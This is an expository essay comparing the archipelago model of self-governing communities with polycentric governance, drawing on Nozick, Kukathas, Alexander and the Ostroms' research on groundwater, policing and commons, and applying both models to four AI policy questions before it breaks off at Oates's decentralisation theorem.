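# Polycentric governance as an alternative to an archipelago of self-governing communities

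## Territorial islands and overlapping authorities: the two proposals

Polycentric governance and the archipelago are two proposals for how people who disagree deeply about values can live side by side without one group writing the rules for all the others. In an archipelago, separate communities each decide nearly all questions for their own members, who have a right to leave, and a limited common authority keeps the peace between communities. In polycentric governance, many formally independent decision centres have overlapping domains and take account of one another. A centre is any public or private body with authority to decide some question for some group, such as a city council, a water district, a medical association or a church.

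Both proposals concern value questions, which are questions about what people ought to allow, require or aim at. Facts alone do not settle them. For example, people who agree on every relevant fact can still disagree about whether a school may teach one religion as true. Artificial intelligence has added many value questions, and some affect far more people than others. The manners of an assistant on one person's phone concern hardly anyone else, while the publication of a model that could help someone design a virus concerns everyone. An arrangement that handles one of these questions well may handle the other badly.

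### The archipelago

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the classic statement of the archipelago idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), though he did not use that name. He starts from a thought experiment in which each person imagines a world to live in, and anyone in that world may leave for another that they imagine. A world lasts only if nobody in it wants to leave. The real-life counterpart, which he calls the framework, is a wide range of communities that people may enter if the members accept them, leave when they wish, and try to reshape.

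Nozick gives several independent arguments for the framework. People differ too much for one way of life to suit them all, and he asks the reader to picture a single society that would be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra and the Buddha. Good things also compete with one another, and people will not all agree on how to trade them off. Nozick then supposes, for the sake of argument, that one kind of society is best for everyone. He thinks people and their relationships are too complicated for anyone to work out its details in advance. It would have to emerge from a filtering process in which many communities run at once and people leave or amend the ones they find defective, so that some communities empty out while others flourish and are imitated. Even someone who is certain that one kind of society is best therefore has a reason to want many communities trying different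 kinds.

The communities need not be liberal. A small communist community may refuse to let a member stay while opting out of equal sharing, since the exemption would change what the group is. Nozick denies a nation the same power. He argues that members of a face-to-face community cannot avoid confronting what offends them, whereas citizens of a nation merely know that some people live differently. That knowledge may make them very unhappy, but in his view it does not harm them. A spillover is an effect of one group's decision on people outside the group, such as smoke that drifts over a boundary. A moral spillover is people's objection to what others do elsewhere, even when it does not otherwise affect them. Nozick expects communities to impinge on one another and wants some means of settling the resulting disputes, but he gives no weight to moral spillovers.

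He concedes that the real world will hold only a limited number of communities, so many people will find none that matches their values exactly and will settle for the closest. He compares a community to a package whose imperfections the buyer accepts because no better package is worth the extra trouble. This is bundling, in which people must accept one package of answers to many separate questions.

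The political theorist Chandran Kukathas gave the archipelago its name and a different foundation. Kukathas (2003), in *The Liberal Archipelago*, makes freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society. Norton (2021), reviewing the book in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that the liberal society is the sea and the associations are the islands. The society counts as liberal because people may form islands and move between them, whatever happens on each. Kukathas's argument rests on a view about conscience. Many liberals, including Will Kymlicka, value toleration because it serves autonomy, the capacity to examine and revise one's way of life, so they would step in when a group denies schooling to its girls. Kukathas doubts that everyone has an interest in such examination. He gives the example of a Muslim fisherman in the Malaysian state of Kelantan who knows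 little of the wider world but has friends, skill, faith and enough to live on, and who might reasonably prefer to avoid challenges to his beliefs.

Most liberals regard free association and exit as necessary, but Kukathas also regards them as sufficient. Norton, though otherwise sympathetic, disagrees. A right to leave is of little use to someone with no education or other means of support, and a child whose parents refuse medical care cannot leave at all. Norton warns that without safeguards for such people the islands could become a "mosaic of tyrannies", a charge Kukathas quotes and tries to answer.

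Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a widely read blog essay, reaches the same conclusion from a dilemma about harm. If government may stop only violence and theft, it cannot ban tobacco billboards, even though more people get cancer where they stand. If it may also stop indirect harms, old disputes reopen and never end, because anyone can allege that gay marriage or home schooling weakens the social fabric. Alexander proposes letting groups act on their own answers separately. He imagines a wizard who reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to found a self-sustaining colony under its own charter. Religious conservatives ban sexual deviancy, Objectivists abolish business regulation, and people who want to lose weight forbid open boxes of donuts in the doctors' lounge.

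The best argument for the archipelago is that people cannot live by some values on their own, because those values depend on a shared setting. A dieter can refuse one donut but cannot create a donut-free workplace by private choice, and a parent who wants a screen-free childhood for their child needs other parents who want the same. A group that controls many rules at once can build such a setting, which an individual choosing item by item usually cannot do.

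### What the common authority does

The three authors differ widely in how much they leave to a central authority above the islands. Nozick equates the framework with the minimal state. Its central authority would stop communities from invading one another, judge the conflicts they cannot settle peacefully, and enforce each person's right to leave. He admits that this right is hard to apply, because someone who leaves may owe the community for an education, be abandoning a family, or be fleeing punishment. Children must also somehow learn about other ways of life, even though their home community may consider it important that they do not. Nozick says he has nothing to add to the standard literature on federations and on checks and balances about how to restrain the central authority.

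Alexander's common government, UniGov, does much more. It runs the only army, halts spillovers such as carbon emissions that threaten other islands, and prevents any community from broadcasting unwanted media at another. It gives a free ticket out to anyone who asks at one of its embassies. It also imposes strict laws on child-rearing and sends a representative to teach every child about the other islands. A neutral capital takes in anyone who wants to come, and special taxes discourage people from raising their children in a high-tax community and then moving away. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex*, asks who staffs this government, who controls it and who writes the curriculum, and points out that the islanders pay taxes to a body in which they have no say. This is a good objection, because whether a child-rearing law is strict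 enough, or an emission harmful enough to stop by force, is a value question. The disagreement that the islands were meant to defuse would therefore return as a disagreement over what UniGov should do. Other forum members replied that Alexander offered a model for judging whether a change moves society towards the islands or away from them, not a blueprint. Alexander himself doubts that the scheme is practical, because there is no empty frontier and very few Americans move to Canada, or even to another state, for political reasons. He recommends only small steps in that direction.

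Kukathas leaves the least to a central authority, denying that even a minimal state is a fit guardian for Nozick's framework. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* sets out some of his reasons. Such a state must collect taxes, which could choke off communities that produce little surplus, and once it guarantees exit it has to make rulings about exit. He thinks anarchy would serve better. *Two constructions of libertarianism* (Kukathas, 2009) presents a stark choice between a Union of Liberty, where a common authority holds every community to rigorous standards of voluntariness, partly for the sake of the children who will grow up there, and a Federation of Liberty, where it does not. The Union can turn into a strong authority with little respect for dissenting moral traditions, and he finds the Federation arguably preferable.

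The islands are also less territorial than the metaphor suggests. Nozick says he does not know whether all the communities will be geographical. Alexander closes by hoping for online subcultures with their own rules. The publisher's summary of Kukathas's book uses the phrase "competing and overlapping jurisdictions", which could also describe polycentric governance. Advocates of an archipelago can therefore fairly claim some of the flexibility of polycentric governance. The two proposals differ only where an island is a general-purpose jurisdiction, a centre that decides many issues for one group, as a state does. Alexander's islands are of this kind, and so are most of the communities Nozick describes. From here on, "archipelago" refers to a set of such general-purpose jurisdictions.

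### Polycentric governance

The rival idea, polycentric governance, began as a defence of fragmented local government. American reformers of the 1950s complained that metropolitan regions, divided among cities, counties and special districts, had "too many governments and not enough government". They proposed a single authority for each region, which critics nicknamed Gargantua. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, argued that different public services call for organisations of different sizes, and that the patchwork might have an order of its own. They called it a polycentric political system, meaning one with many formally independent centres of decision making.

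Their definition starts with formal independence. Whether the centres actually act alone or depend on one another has to be investigated in each case. The centres form a system to the extent that they take each other into account when they compete, make contracts and cooperate, or turn to a common mechanism to resolve their conflicts. Pasadena, in southern California, suffered badly from smog but was far too small to control the air it shared with its neighbours, so county districts took on air pollution, and later the state government took a growing part. Pasadena still decided other matters. An air pollution district is a single-issue jurisdiction, a centre that decides one kind of question and whose members may belong to different centres for other questions. City, county and state are nested, with the smaller centres inside the domain of the larger. A footnote in the 1961 article extends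 the concept beyond cities to the administration of rivers and of international affairs.

Vincent Ostrom, a political scientist and the first-named of the article's three authors, later wrote in *Polycentricity* (Ostrom 1972) that he and his co-authors had seriously neglected the general rules within which independent centres adjust to one another. He borrowed this emphasis from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who used the word "polycentric" for orders such as markets and the common law. Traders adjust to each other's prices without taking commands, but they can do so only because courts enforce property and contracts. The claim for polycentric order had always been conditional, and by 1972 Ostrom was stating three conditions for it to work efficiently: the units must match the scale of the effects they deal with, they must find ways to cooperate where cooperation benefits them, and some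 other arrangement must exist for resolving their conflicts. Elinor Ostrom, his wife and colleague, went on to study how communities manage common-pool resources such as fisheries and groundwater basins, which are hard to fence off and which each user depletes for the others.

Polycentric governance differs from decentralisation, in which one centre lends out some of its power and can take it back. A ministry that lets its regional offices set their own policies, for example, can withdraw that permission at any time. In a polycentric order, each centre holds its authority in its own right, under rules that also bind the others, and no single office has the final monopoly on legitimate force.

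Federalism comes much closer to polycentric governance. Ostrom treats the American constitution as a polycentric design because citizens live under state and national governments at the same time, each with limited powers, and can turn to one for a remedy that the other refuses. But a federation in the usual sense shares authority among general-purpose governments, most of which govern a territory. Polycentric governance, of which federalism is one form, also includes special districts, courts, professional bodies and private associations.

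Polycentric governance differs from anarchy in its need for enforcement. Ostrom insists that laws never enforce themselves and that some people must have the power to impose sanctions on others. He rejects the inference, which he finds in Thomas Hobbes and the legal theorist John Austin, that this power must rest with one sovereign. A sovereign who makes and enforces all the law stands above it, so nobody can hold that sovereign to a constitution. Ostrom proposes instead several centres of authority that can block one another, and citizens willing to challenge unlawful acts and risk punishment for it. He adds that no one has yet conceived of a government in which a specialised enforcer upholds the constitution. If he is right, this is a difficulty for UniGov, whose main task is to enforce the terms of the archipelago and which has no other centre to check it.

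Polycentric governance has a difficulty that the archipelago mostly avoids. When several centres have authority over the same person, they will sometimes make incompatible decisions, so the order needs a conflict rule to determine which centre prevails. On an island, it is usually clear who decides.

The two proposals also differ in how people hold authorities in check, which they can do by exit (leaving an authority) or voice (taking part in its decisions). The archipelago relies on exit, but an island's rules come as a package, so a member who objects to one rule has to leave all of them behind, along with a house, a job and friends. In a polycentric order, a person can often quit one centre and keep the rest. But people then have many centres to watch, and it is hard to take an effective part in the decisions of a dozen.

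### Four questions about AI

Four value questions, ordered from narrowest to widest scope, illustrate the comparison. The first is how blunt or devout one person's AI assistant should be. It might tell its user plainly that a business plan is hopeless or soften the news, and it might speak from within the user's faith or stay outside it. The second is whether schoolchildren may use generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. The answer affects classmates who compete for the same marks and teachers who have to judge whose work they are reading.

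Another question is whether a companion chatbot, a program that keeps up a continuing personal relationship with its user, may act as a romantic partner to a minor. The company may be in another country, and many adults with no connection to the family will object strongly, which makes this the clearest case of moral spillover among the four. The last question is whether a developer may release a model that could help someone design a pathogen, either by offering public access or by publishing the model itself for anyone to copy and run. Published copies cannot be recalled, and an epidemic would spread beyond the island that allowed the release.

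The founding texts of both proposals predate these products, so the table applies the texts' principles to them. The polycentric column shows one of several plausible ways to divide authority.

| Question | Who feels the effects | Archipelago | Polycentric governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| How blunt or devout should one person's assistant be? | Mainly the user | The island, whose charter may leave it to the user | The user, with guidance from any group the user has joined |
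| May schoolchildren use generative AI? | Pupils, parents, teachers | The island | A school authority, alongside parents and examining bodies |
| May a companion chatbot act as a minor's romantic partner? | The child and family; distant objectors | The island, above any minimum the common authority sets for children | Parents, within limits from a child-protection body with power over the companies |
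| May a developer release a model that could help design a pathogen? | Potentially everyone | The common authority, because of the spillover | National regulators nested under an international body |

The two columns are nearly the same for the pathogen, because even an archipelago needs someone to stop one island from endangering the others. Nozick's authority could probably claim the power to do this as a defence against aggression, and UniGov certainly could. Kukathas's Federation would have trouble finding anyone to do it. The archipelagists disagree about the companion chatbot. Alexander's strict laws on child-rearing might well forbid it everywhere, while Nozick mainly asks that children learn about the alternatives, and Kukathas would let each community decide.

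The two proposals differ most over the assistant and the school. A family might want a devout assistant at home, a school that uses AI freely, and a firm ban on romantic chatbots for children. Under polycentric governance, the family can look to a different authority for each, while under the archipelago it must find an island that combines all three. The archipelagist can reply that these questions are hard to separate. A school that forbids AI achieves little if every pupil carries an unrestricted assistant, and a devout community may need to set rules for the home, the classroom and chatbots together to preserve its way of life. The case for islands is strong if this reply holds for most value questions, but if it holds for only a few, those few don't justify bundling the rest.

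## What the Ostroms found, and whether it carries over to values

The case for deciding questions separately assumes that many overlapping authorities can work without falling into chaos. Elinor and Vincent Ostrom and their colleagues spent decades testing that assumption on water supply, policing and shared natural resources. None of this research was about how people with opposed values can live together. It therefore matters both how strong the results are in those areas and how far they apply outside them.

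### The groundwater under Los Angeles

In her doctoral dissertation, *Public Entrepreneurship* (1965), Elinor Ostrom followed the users of West Basin, a groundwater basin under the coastal cities of the Los Angeles plain, from 1945 to 1963. Water sinks into the ground in the San Gabriel Valley, flows through Central Basin, and crosses a fault into West Basin, the last of the three connected basins. By the 1930s users regularly pumped out more fresh water than flowed in. Water levels near the coast fell below sea level, and seawater began to seep in. Between 1932 and 1945 about 400,000 acre-feet of salt water entered the basin (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot). In the mid-1940s salty irrigation water killed the grass in parks and on school lawns.

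About 310 enterprises were pumping groundwater in 1945. Ten oil companies took 36 per cent of it, and the rest went to cities, private water companies, factories and some 250 others, most of them farmers. Each saw the others as competitors. Firms kept quiet about falling levels in their own wells and pumped more to strengthen their legal claims in case of a challenge. Nobody knew how much water users took out in total or how much flowed in, and a firm that pumped less would only have left more for its rivals.

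In 1945 the main pumpers founded the West Basin Water Association to share what they knew and argue about remedies. They would not pump less until they had other water to use, and the most likely source was the Colorado River. A regional wholesaler sold that water to its member areas, so the association's members proposed a new district that would cover the whole basin and join the wholesaler. The proposal failed because inland communities had no salt in their wells and refused to pay property taxes to help the beach towns. The coastal communities then formed a smaller district in November 1947. Within two years the inland communities recognised that they shared the problem and asked to join.

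Rationing took longer. In October 1945 two water companies and a city sued the other pumpers, and the court asked a state agency to establish the facts. The agency reported in 1952 that the basin could safely yield 30,000 acre-feet a year, while users were pumping 90,000. Most large producers rejected the two-thirds cut this required. After three years of bargaining, 46 producers who pumped more than three-quarters of the total agreed to cut by a quarter, and those who found this hardest could buy pumping allowances from others. The court appointed a state agency as watermaster to supervise this interim agreement. The final judgment in 1961 fixed the rights of 99 parties at a total of 64,000 acre-feet and kept the watermaster on to check compliance each year. The city of Hawthorne refused to sign, pumped more in the meantime, and lost its appeal.

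The pumpers also wanted to hold back seawater by injecting fresh water into a line of wells along the coast. By the end of 1953, the county flood control district had tested the idea successfully in a one-mile trial with state money. There was disagreement about who should pay for the full barrier. Private water companies wanted a tax on land, because cheap groundwater had made the land valuable. Many cities wanted a tax on pumping, which would fall on the heaviest users. The settlement used both taxes. By then the pumpers had also realised that West Basin was too small a unit, because pumping in Central Basin reduced the flow into West Basin, and a barrier on the coast would in time protect both. In 1959 they created a district that covered both basins.

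| Body | Whom it covered | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| West Basin Water Association | The main pumpers in the basin | Shared information, negotiated |
| West Basin Municipal Water District | Coastal communities, later the inland ones too | Imported Colorado River water |
| Court and watermaster | 99 holders of pumping rights | Rationed pumping |
| A zone of the county flood control district | Landowners in the basin, except in the cities of Los Angeles and Long Beach | Paid to build the barrier |
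| Central and West Basin Water Replenishment District | Both basins | Taxed pumping and bought water to refill the ground |

Between 1945 and 1963 total water use in West Basin doubled, while groundwater pumping fell by 21 per cent. Water levels steadied, and the salt advanced more slowly. Ostrom concluded that the users had met their physical goals without handing the basin to a single manager. She also judged the programme "non-optimum" in economic terms, because its rules did not make pumpers take full account of the costs they imposed on others.

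Few basins have done what West Basin's users did. Ayres, Edwards and Libecap counted 309 Californian basins where landowners could pump without limit, 105 with weak management plans, and only 31 where users had gone through the courts to define their rights. They found that agreement becomes more expensive as a basin and its number of users grow. Going to court is also slow. Every landowner must receive written notice, and any who disagrees may appeal, according to CEnREP's *Collective Management of Groundwater* (2018), a North Carolina State University summary of this research. California now requires local agencies in its more heavily used basins to set up a joint authority. The settlements can also become rigid. According to UCLA's account of the Los Angeles basins, pumping and storage rights there have stayed fixed for decades and will probably have to change if cities are to store more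 water for droughts.

### Large and small police forces

In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested whether large police forces did better work for less money, as reformers who wanted one government for each metropolitan area expected. They compared similar neighbourhoods in Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis, some with their own small police force and others served by a big city's force. Other researchers repeated the comparison in Grand Rapids and Nashville. In white, middle-class neighbourhoods, forces that served fewer than 20,000 people gave better service than forces that served 200,000 to 450,000, at similar or lower cost. Across all these cities, the researchers found no case where a large, centralised force did better than smaller ones on a range of measures.

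Ostrom and Whitaker's *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness* compared village and city policing in the Chicago area for Black residents, who were much less satisfied with the police than white Americans were. They surveyed people in Phoenix and East Chicago Heights, two poor villages with their own governments, and in three Chicago neighbourhoods with similar incomes, ages and occupations. The village forces had a few full-time officers and some part-timers who earned $1.60 an hour. One lieutenant usually drove his own car on duty to save the village money. Each village spent about $40,000 a year on policing, while Chicago spent an estimated $500,000 or more on each of the three neighbourhoods.

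The villagers gave better reports on seven of the survey's fifteen measures of police service. For instance, 46 per cent of them thought that their police treated everyone equally under the law, compared with 18 per cent of the Chicago residents. The two groups were about level on the other eight measures, and rates of victimisation were almost the same. So the villages got service at least as good for about 7 per cent of the money.

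Ostrom and Whitaker warned against generalising from five neighbourhoods. Researchers also had no agreed way to measure what a police force produces, so the results depend on what residents reported, and a few of the measures rest on about thirty to fifty answers from each group. The villages did not cover all their own costs. The county sheriff investigated serious crimes and did laboratory work for them. One village had long paid for most of its policing with fines from a speed trap, so much of the money came from passing drivers who had no vote there.

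Ostrom, Whitaker and Roger Parks later studied policing in 80 metropolitan areas. Having many forces led to little duplication, because two forces rarely provided the same service to the same residents. Areas with many independent patrol forces got more out of their resources, and so did areas where only a few producers ran the crime laboratories and radio communications. This is good evidence for polycentric theory's central claim that different tasks call for organisations of different sizes.

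Later experience has been less encouraging. *The Relevance of the Municipality Debate for the Solution of Collective Action Problems*, a working paper from the Hayek Program at the Mercatus Center, treats Ostrom's results as support for community policing, in which officers work closely with residents. It reports that community policing spread widely but was generally ineffective and often did not last. It attributes this to a poor fit between the organisations that share responsibility for public safety, along with federal incentives and the militarisation of the police. This criticism matters most for anyone who hopes to copy the style of a small force, because a city can tell its officers to attend neighbourhood meetings without giving the neighbourhood the power over them that the villages in the Chicago study had. It also applies to polycentric governance itself, because a local body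 that depends on other bodies for money can stray from its purpose when they change the terms.

An advocate of the archipelago can claim the Chicago result too. The villages were small, fairly homogeneous, general-purpose jurisdictions whose elected trustees decided many issues. Ostrom and Whitaker cite related research by M. Mitchell on residents with a strong racial identity. Those who lived in Chicago were extremely negative about the legitimacy of local institutions, while those in the villages supported theirs more than their neighbours did. An archipelagist would predict this when a minority governs itself. However, the villages never tried to do everything themselves. They needed the sheriff and had agreements with nearby white communities for emergency help.

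### The eight design principles

Elinor Ostrom's best-known work began as a search for the particular rules that keep a common-pool resource from ruin. Her team screened more than 500 case studies and coded 44 groups of fishers and 47 irrigation systems in detail, but the successful communities used rules that differed widely from one another. The case studies described 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what those users could do.

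Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, looked instead for more general features that long-lived institutions shared. Her examples included mountain pastures in Switzerland, village commons in Japan, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, some of them centuries old. She identified eight features, which she called design principles, and described the list as "quite speculative".

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the list against 91 later studies. (A longer working-paper version, *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (2009), covered 112.) They coded 77 cases, recording for each which principles the community met and whether it managed its resource successfully. Many cases lacked information on some principles. A case fits a principle if the community met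 the principle and succeeded, or did not meet it and failed. The table shows their counts, with three principles each split into two parts.

| Principle | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries: who may use the resource | 53 | 10 |
| 1. Clear boundaries: where the resource begins and ends | 29 | 13 |
| 2. Rules that suit local conditions | 25 | 5 |
| 2. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 20 | 2 |
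| 3. Most people under the rules can help to change them | 36 | 13 |
| 4. Monitors watch the users and the resource | 50 | 13 |
| 4. The monitors are users or answer to them | 35 | 3 |
| 5. Penalties start small and rise with the offence | 25 | 11 |
| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 32 | 10 |
| 7. Outside authorities let users make their own rules | 35 | 16 |
| 8. Nested layers of organisation | 34 | 17 |

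At least twice as many cases support each principle as contradict it. The support is strongest for monitors who answer to the users and for benefits that match contributions. It is weakest for nested layers, the only principle whose link with success was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Among communities with information on nesting, 27 of the 31 that succeeded had nested layers, but so did 13 of the 20 that failed.

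The best-supported principles describe how a group runs itself, and a community on an island could follow them as easily as a water district could. The two with the weakest support, outside recognition and nesting, describe how the group relates to larger authorities, which is what distinguishes polycentric governance from an archipelago.

The review has limits. The reviewers worked at Indiana University, where Ostrom had built her research programme, though they guarded against bias by relying on each study's conclusions rather than their own impressions. A link between a principle and success also does not show which caused the other. One study of 95 forests in India found more guards where the forest was in worse condition, probably because villagers hire guards once there is trouble.

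Three of the principles bear directly on overlapping authority. The first requires clear boundaries. Ostrom argued that people will not invest in a resource if outsiders can take the benefit, and that when anyone can take as much as they like, everyone has reason to take what they can before it is gone. Boundaries are not enough, since a closed group can still exhaust its own resource. The boundary principle drew the most criticism. Some critics think it too rigid, and Cox and colleagues cite herders in the African Sahel, whose grazing areas overlap and who negotiate access as they go.

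The seventh principle requires outside authorities to respect the users' right to organise. Farmers in Alicante, Spain, took the initiative in building a dam in 1594 that doubled their irrigation water. The dam was so valuable that the crown took it over in 1739 and kept it for a century. After the farmers got it back, they waited another 25 years for the right to choose their own officers, then lost that right in the Spanish Civil War and did not regain it until 1950. Less dramatic interference can also do harm. In Nepal, the municipality of Dhulikhel banned villagers from taking anything from a forest, including the fallen twigs and leaves they had always gathered. Few people obeyed, and the forest deteriorated.

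The eighth principle, nesting, applies to resources that are part of a larger system. Nine irrigation societies in the northern Philippines share a dam made of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock. Floods destroy it at least once a year. Each society has 20 to 73 members and runs its own affairs. The heads of all nine sit on a joint board that decides when to rebuild, and each society sends workers and materials. In 1980 the average member owed about 39 days of this hard and sometimes dangerous work, and attendance was about 94 per cent. Many members belonged to more than one society, so a farmer with dry land at the end of one canal often had well-watered land on another.

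### A commons in the laboratory

Field cases cannot separate the effect of one rule from everything else in a community, so Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner built a commons in the laboratory and published their main result on sanctions in 1992. Eight people each received tokens to divide between a private market with a fixed return and a shared one whose return depended on what everyone put in. A player with *e* tokens who put *x* of them into the shared market earned

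*w*(*e* − *x*) + (*x*/*X*) · *F*(*X*)

where *w* is the return on each private token, *X* is the group's total in the shared market, and *F*(*X*) is the total that the shared market pays out. Players divided this payout in proportion to the tokens they put in. An extra token therefore won its owner a larger share, but once the market was crowded it lowered the return on everyone else's tokens. The group as a whole did best with 36 tokens in the shared market. Game theory predicts that self-interested players will put in 64, and groups that could not communicate put in even more than that.

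When players could meet and talk between rounds, they did much better, although their promises were not binding and standard theory predicts that talk will make no difference. When they could not talk but could pay to fine one another, they fined so often that the cost outweighed the gain from better behaviour. Some fines looked like revenge for earlier ones. Groups that could talk and chose to set up their own system of fines did best, earning 90 per cent of the maximum after subtracting the fines.

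A later experiment in Colombia suggests that it matters who makes the rule. Juan-Camilo Cardenas and his colleagues ran a similar game, about harvesting from a forest, in ten villages. In five of them, the players could talk to each other. In the other five, the experimenters set a harvest limit at the level best for the group, with a small chance of inspection and a penalty for exceeding it. Players under the imposed limit took more than those who could only talk.

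### From resources to values

Some writers have proposed governing AI as a commons, but most value questions lack the features that made these cases manageable. A groundwater basin can run dry, its users are known, and engineers can estimate how much water it yields. When people dispute whether a school may teach one religion as true, the teaching doesn't use up a shared stock, many of the people who care about the answer will never enter the school, and nobody can measure how much of the teaching is safe.

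A more serious difference is motive. Every pumper in West Basin would have lost if seawater had ruined the basin, and every player in the laboratory wanted more money. Talk worked because it helped them reach a result they all preferred. People who disagree about religious schooling may have no such result to reach, and they can still want opposite things after years of talk have helped them understand one another better.

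Ostrom's choice of cases is another reason to doubt that her findings carry over to values. She drew her design principles largely from communities that she selected because they had lasted. These communities had stable populations who expected their grandchildren to farm the same land, and none had large differences in wealth, ethnicity or other traits that might have divided them strongly. They therefore lacked the deep disagreement that the archipelago is meant to handle. The later cases that Cox and colleagues reviewed are more varied, but they also concern natural resources.

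Defenders of polycentric governance can best reply that the resource cases were never purely technical. West Basin's users had to decide who ought to pay for the barrier, which is a value question, and they settled it by taxing both land and pumping, without agreeing on a principle of fairness. They also treated the measured yield as a starting point for negotiation, settling on 64,000 acre-feet when the engineers' figure was 30,000. But a tax or a water quota can be set anywhere between two extremes, so each side can give up a little, and there is often no such middle point when people disagree about whether to permit a practice at all. The Ostroms' evidence therefore applies best to value questions that people can divide, for example by setting different rules for different ages, places or uses.

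Some of the results concern why people obey rules, and these carry over to values more easily. People comply more readily with rules they helped to make, under monitors who answer to them, and there is no obvious reason this should hold for fishing limits but not for a school's AI policy. The Chicago villagers' view that their police treated people equally is also evidence about a value. But these results support local control in general, which an archipelago can also offer.

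West Basin suggests that overlapping authority can satisfy the first design principle, clear boundaries, even though one person may belong to several bodies at once. Its water district, its holders of pumping rights and its replenishment district each had a definite membership, and no two covered the same set of people. The boundaries differed between issues but were clear for each one, so a pumper could know which body imported water, which set the pumping limit and which collected the tax.

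This answer depends on people agreeing where one issue ends and the next begins. That was fairly easy with water, because hydrologists could trace how the basins connected. In disputes over values, people often disagree about the boundaries too. Parents may see a companion chatbot as a matter of upbringing, while the company calls it a product and a church calls it a threat to marriage. Each description would put a different authority in charge. On an island, the same body decides the matter whichever description is right. This gives the archipelago an advantage that grows with the number of questions people describe in incompatible ways.

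### Which of the four AI questions resemble a commons

How blunt or devout one person's assistant should be has the least in common with groundwater. One user's choice takes nothing from another, so there is nothing to ration and no free riding to prevent. An archipelagist can answer that a devout community's way of life is itself a kind of commons, because each member who turns to a secular assistant makes the shared practice a little harder for the rest to keep up. That is plausible for a group whose members have chosen to live by common rules. But a congregation can set a rule about assistants for its members, as a single-issue jurisdiction, without also governing their schools and taxes.

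Generative AI in schools comes closest to a commons. A pupil who hands in an AI-written essay may gain a better mark, but as others do the same, teachers trust everyone's work less and marks become a less reliable measure of ability. Schools already have a roll that identifies the users, teachers who act as monitors, and penalties that start small. The resemblance ends there, because parents disagree about the purpose of schooling. Some want their children to write unaided and others want them to master the new tools, and no estimate of a safe yield will settle that. However, a school can divide the question by allowing AI in one subject or year and forbidding it in another.

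A romantic chatbot for minors resembles a commons only from the companies' side. If children will pay for one, a company that refuses to offer it may lose customers to a company that does, much as a pumper who held back lost water to a rival. A monitored agreement between companies could help with that. But it would not settle whether such a relationship is good for a child at all, which is what the parents are asking. The distant objectors do not fit the commons model either, because they are not users and would fall outside any boundary drawn around users.

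On whether to release a model that could help someone design a pathogen, people share an interest that is partly or wholly missing from the other three questions. Almost nobody wants an epidemic, just as no pumper wanted salt in the wells. Like the atmosphere, a new disease crosses borders, so the principle of nested layers applies. But the principles on monitoring and penalties work only if a community can survive a breach and learn from it. A fisher who takes too much pays a small fine, and the fish recover. In West Basin, sixteen years passed between the first lawsuit and the final judgment, while the salt crept inland. Once a developer has published a dangerous model for anyone to copy, a small first penalty comes too late, and regulators may not get a second chance to prevent an epidemic.

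## Matching each question to the people it affects

In an archipelago, each community decides nearly every question for itself. A polycentric order divides questions among many centres, so it needs a rule for assigning them. The usual rule is to give each question to the smallest body that includes everyone the decision affects. Scholars developed this rule for streetlights, parks and sewers, where they can often measure who benefits and who pays. It is harder to apply to questions of value, because people who disagree about what to allow often also disagree about whom it affects.

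### Fiscal equivalence

Olson (1969) named this rule in economics in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"*. As von Hagen (2002) explains in *Fiscal Federalism and Political Decision Structures*, a policy meets Olson's standard when the area that benefits from it matches the territory of the government that runs and pays for it. If the benefits or harms reach past the boundary, the government has no reason to count them, so it does too little of what helps outsiders and too much of what hurts them. The opposite mismatch, in which a policy affects only part of the territory, is called an "internality". An example would be a national vote on the lamps in one street, because most of the people voting and paying would never walk there.

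The principle calls for governments of several sizes at once, because services differ in reach, from an army that protects a whole country to a park that serves a neighbourhood. Musgrave (1971), in *Economics of Fiscal Federalism*, concluded that this matching requires different but overlapping jurisdictions. *Federalism and Clubs* (1992) described a "functional federalism" in which overlapping jurisdictions, with no fixed ranking, each provide one class of public goods, and suggested that Western Europe might be moving towards it. Economists studying taxes and spending thus arrived at something close to polycentric governance.

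The 1961 article by Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, which Ostrom reprinted in *The Meaning of American Federalism* (1991), had already listed four criteria for the size of a public body: control, efficiency, political representation and self-determination. Control requires the body's boundaries to take in the events it is supposed to manage, as Pasadena's did not with smog. Efficiency can depend on sharing, since a machine that paints centre lines on roads may be worth buying only if several small towns share it. Political representation requires that the same people live under the body providing a service, are affected by its decisions and have their views counted when it decides. A city that discharges its sewage below its own boundary affects people who have no say in its decisions. A city of three million that plans one neighbourhood's playground gives a say to people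 who may not want one, and the results can be capricious. Self-determination lets local residents choose whether to form a government and what it should attend to.

Ostrom and colleagues admit that these criteria sometimes conflict. They also think an exact match is impractical, because there are many more public goods than there can be governments, and the group a decision affects changes over time. But a body of the wrong size can often make an agreement with its neighbours, or set up a smaller decision-making group within itself, without changing its formal boundaries.

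A small authority can meet the efficiency criterion because the body that decides on a service need not be the one that produces it. *Rightsizing Los Angeles Government* (Oakerson and Svorny, 2005) gives the example of Dana Point, a Californian city of 35,000 people that buys its policing from the county sheriff. Nine other cities share one fire dispatch centre, which sends the nearest crew whichever city the fire is in. Deciding and producing can also be separated with AI. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, but a school district or a congregation can decide how the system it uses should behave and buy one that follows its rules.

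### Two towns and one rule

The economist Wallace Oates showed in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972) what people lose when a decision is made at too high a level of government. According to his decentralisation theorem, if central provision saves no money and one jurisdiction's decisions don't affect others, letting each jurisdiction choose its own level of provision leaves people at least as well off as any uniform level would, and usually better off.

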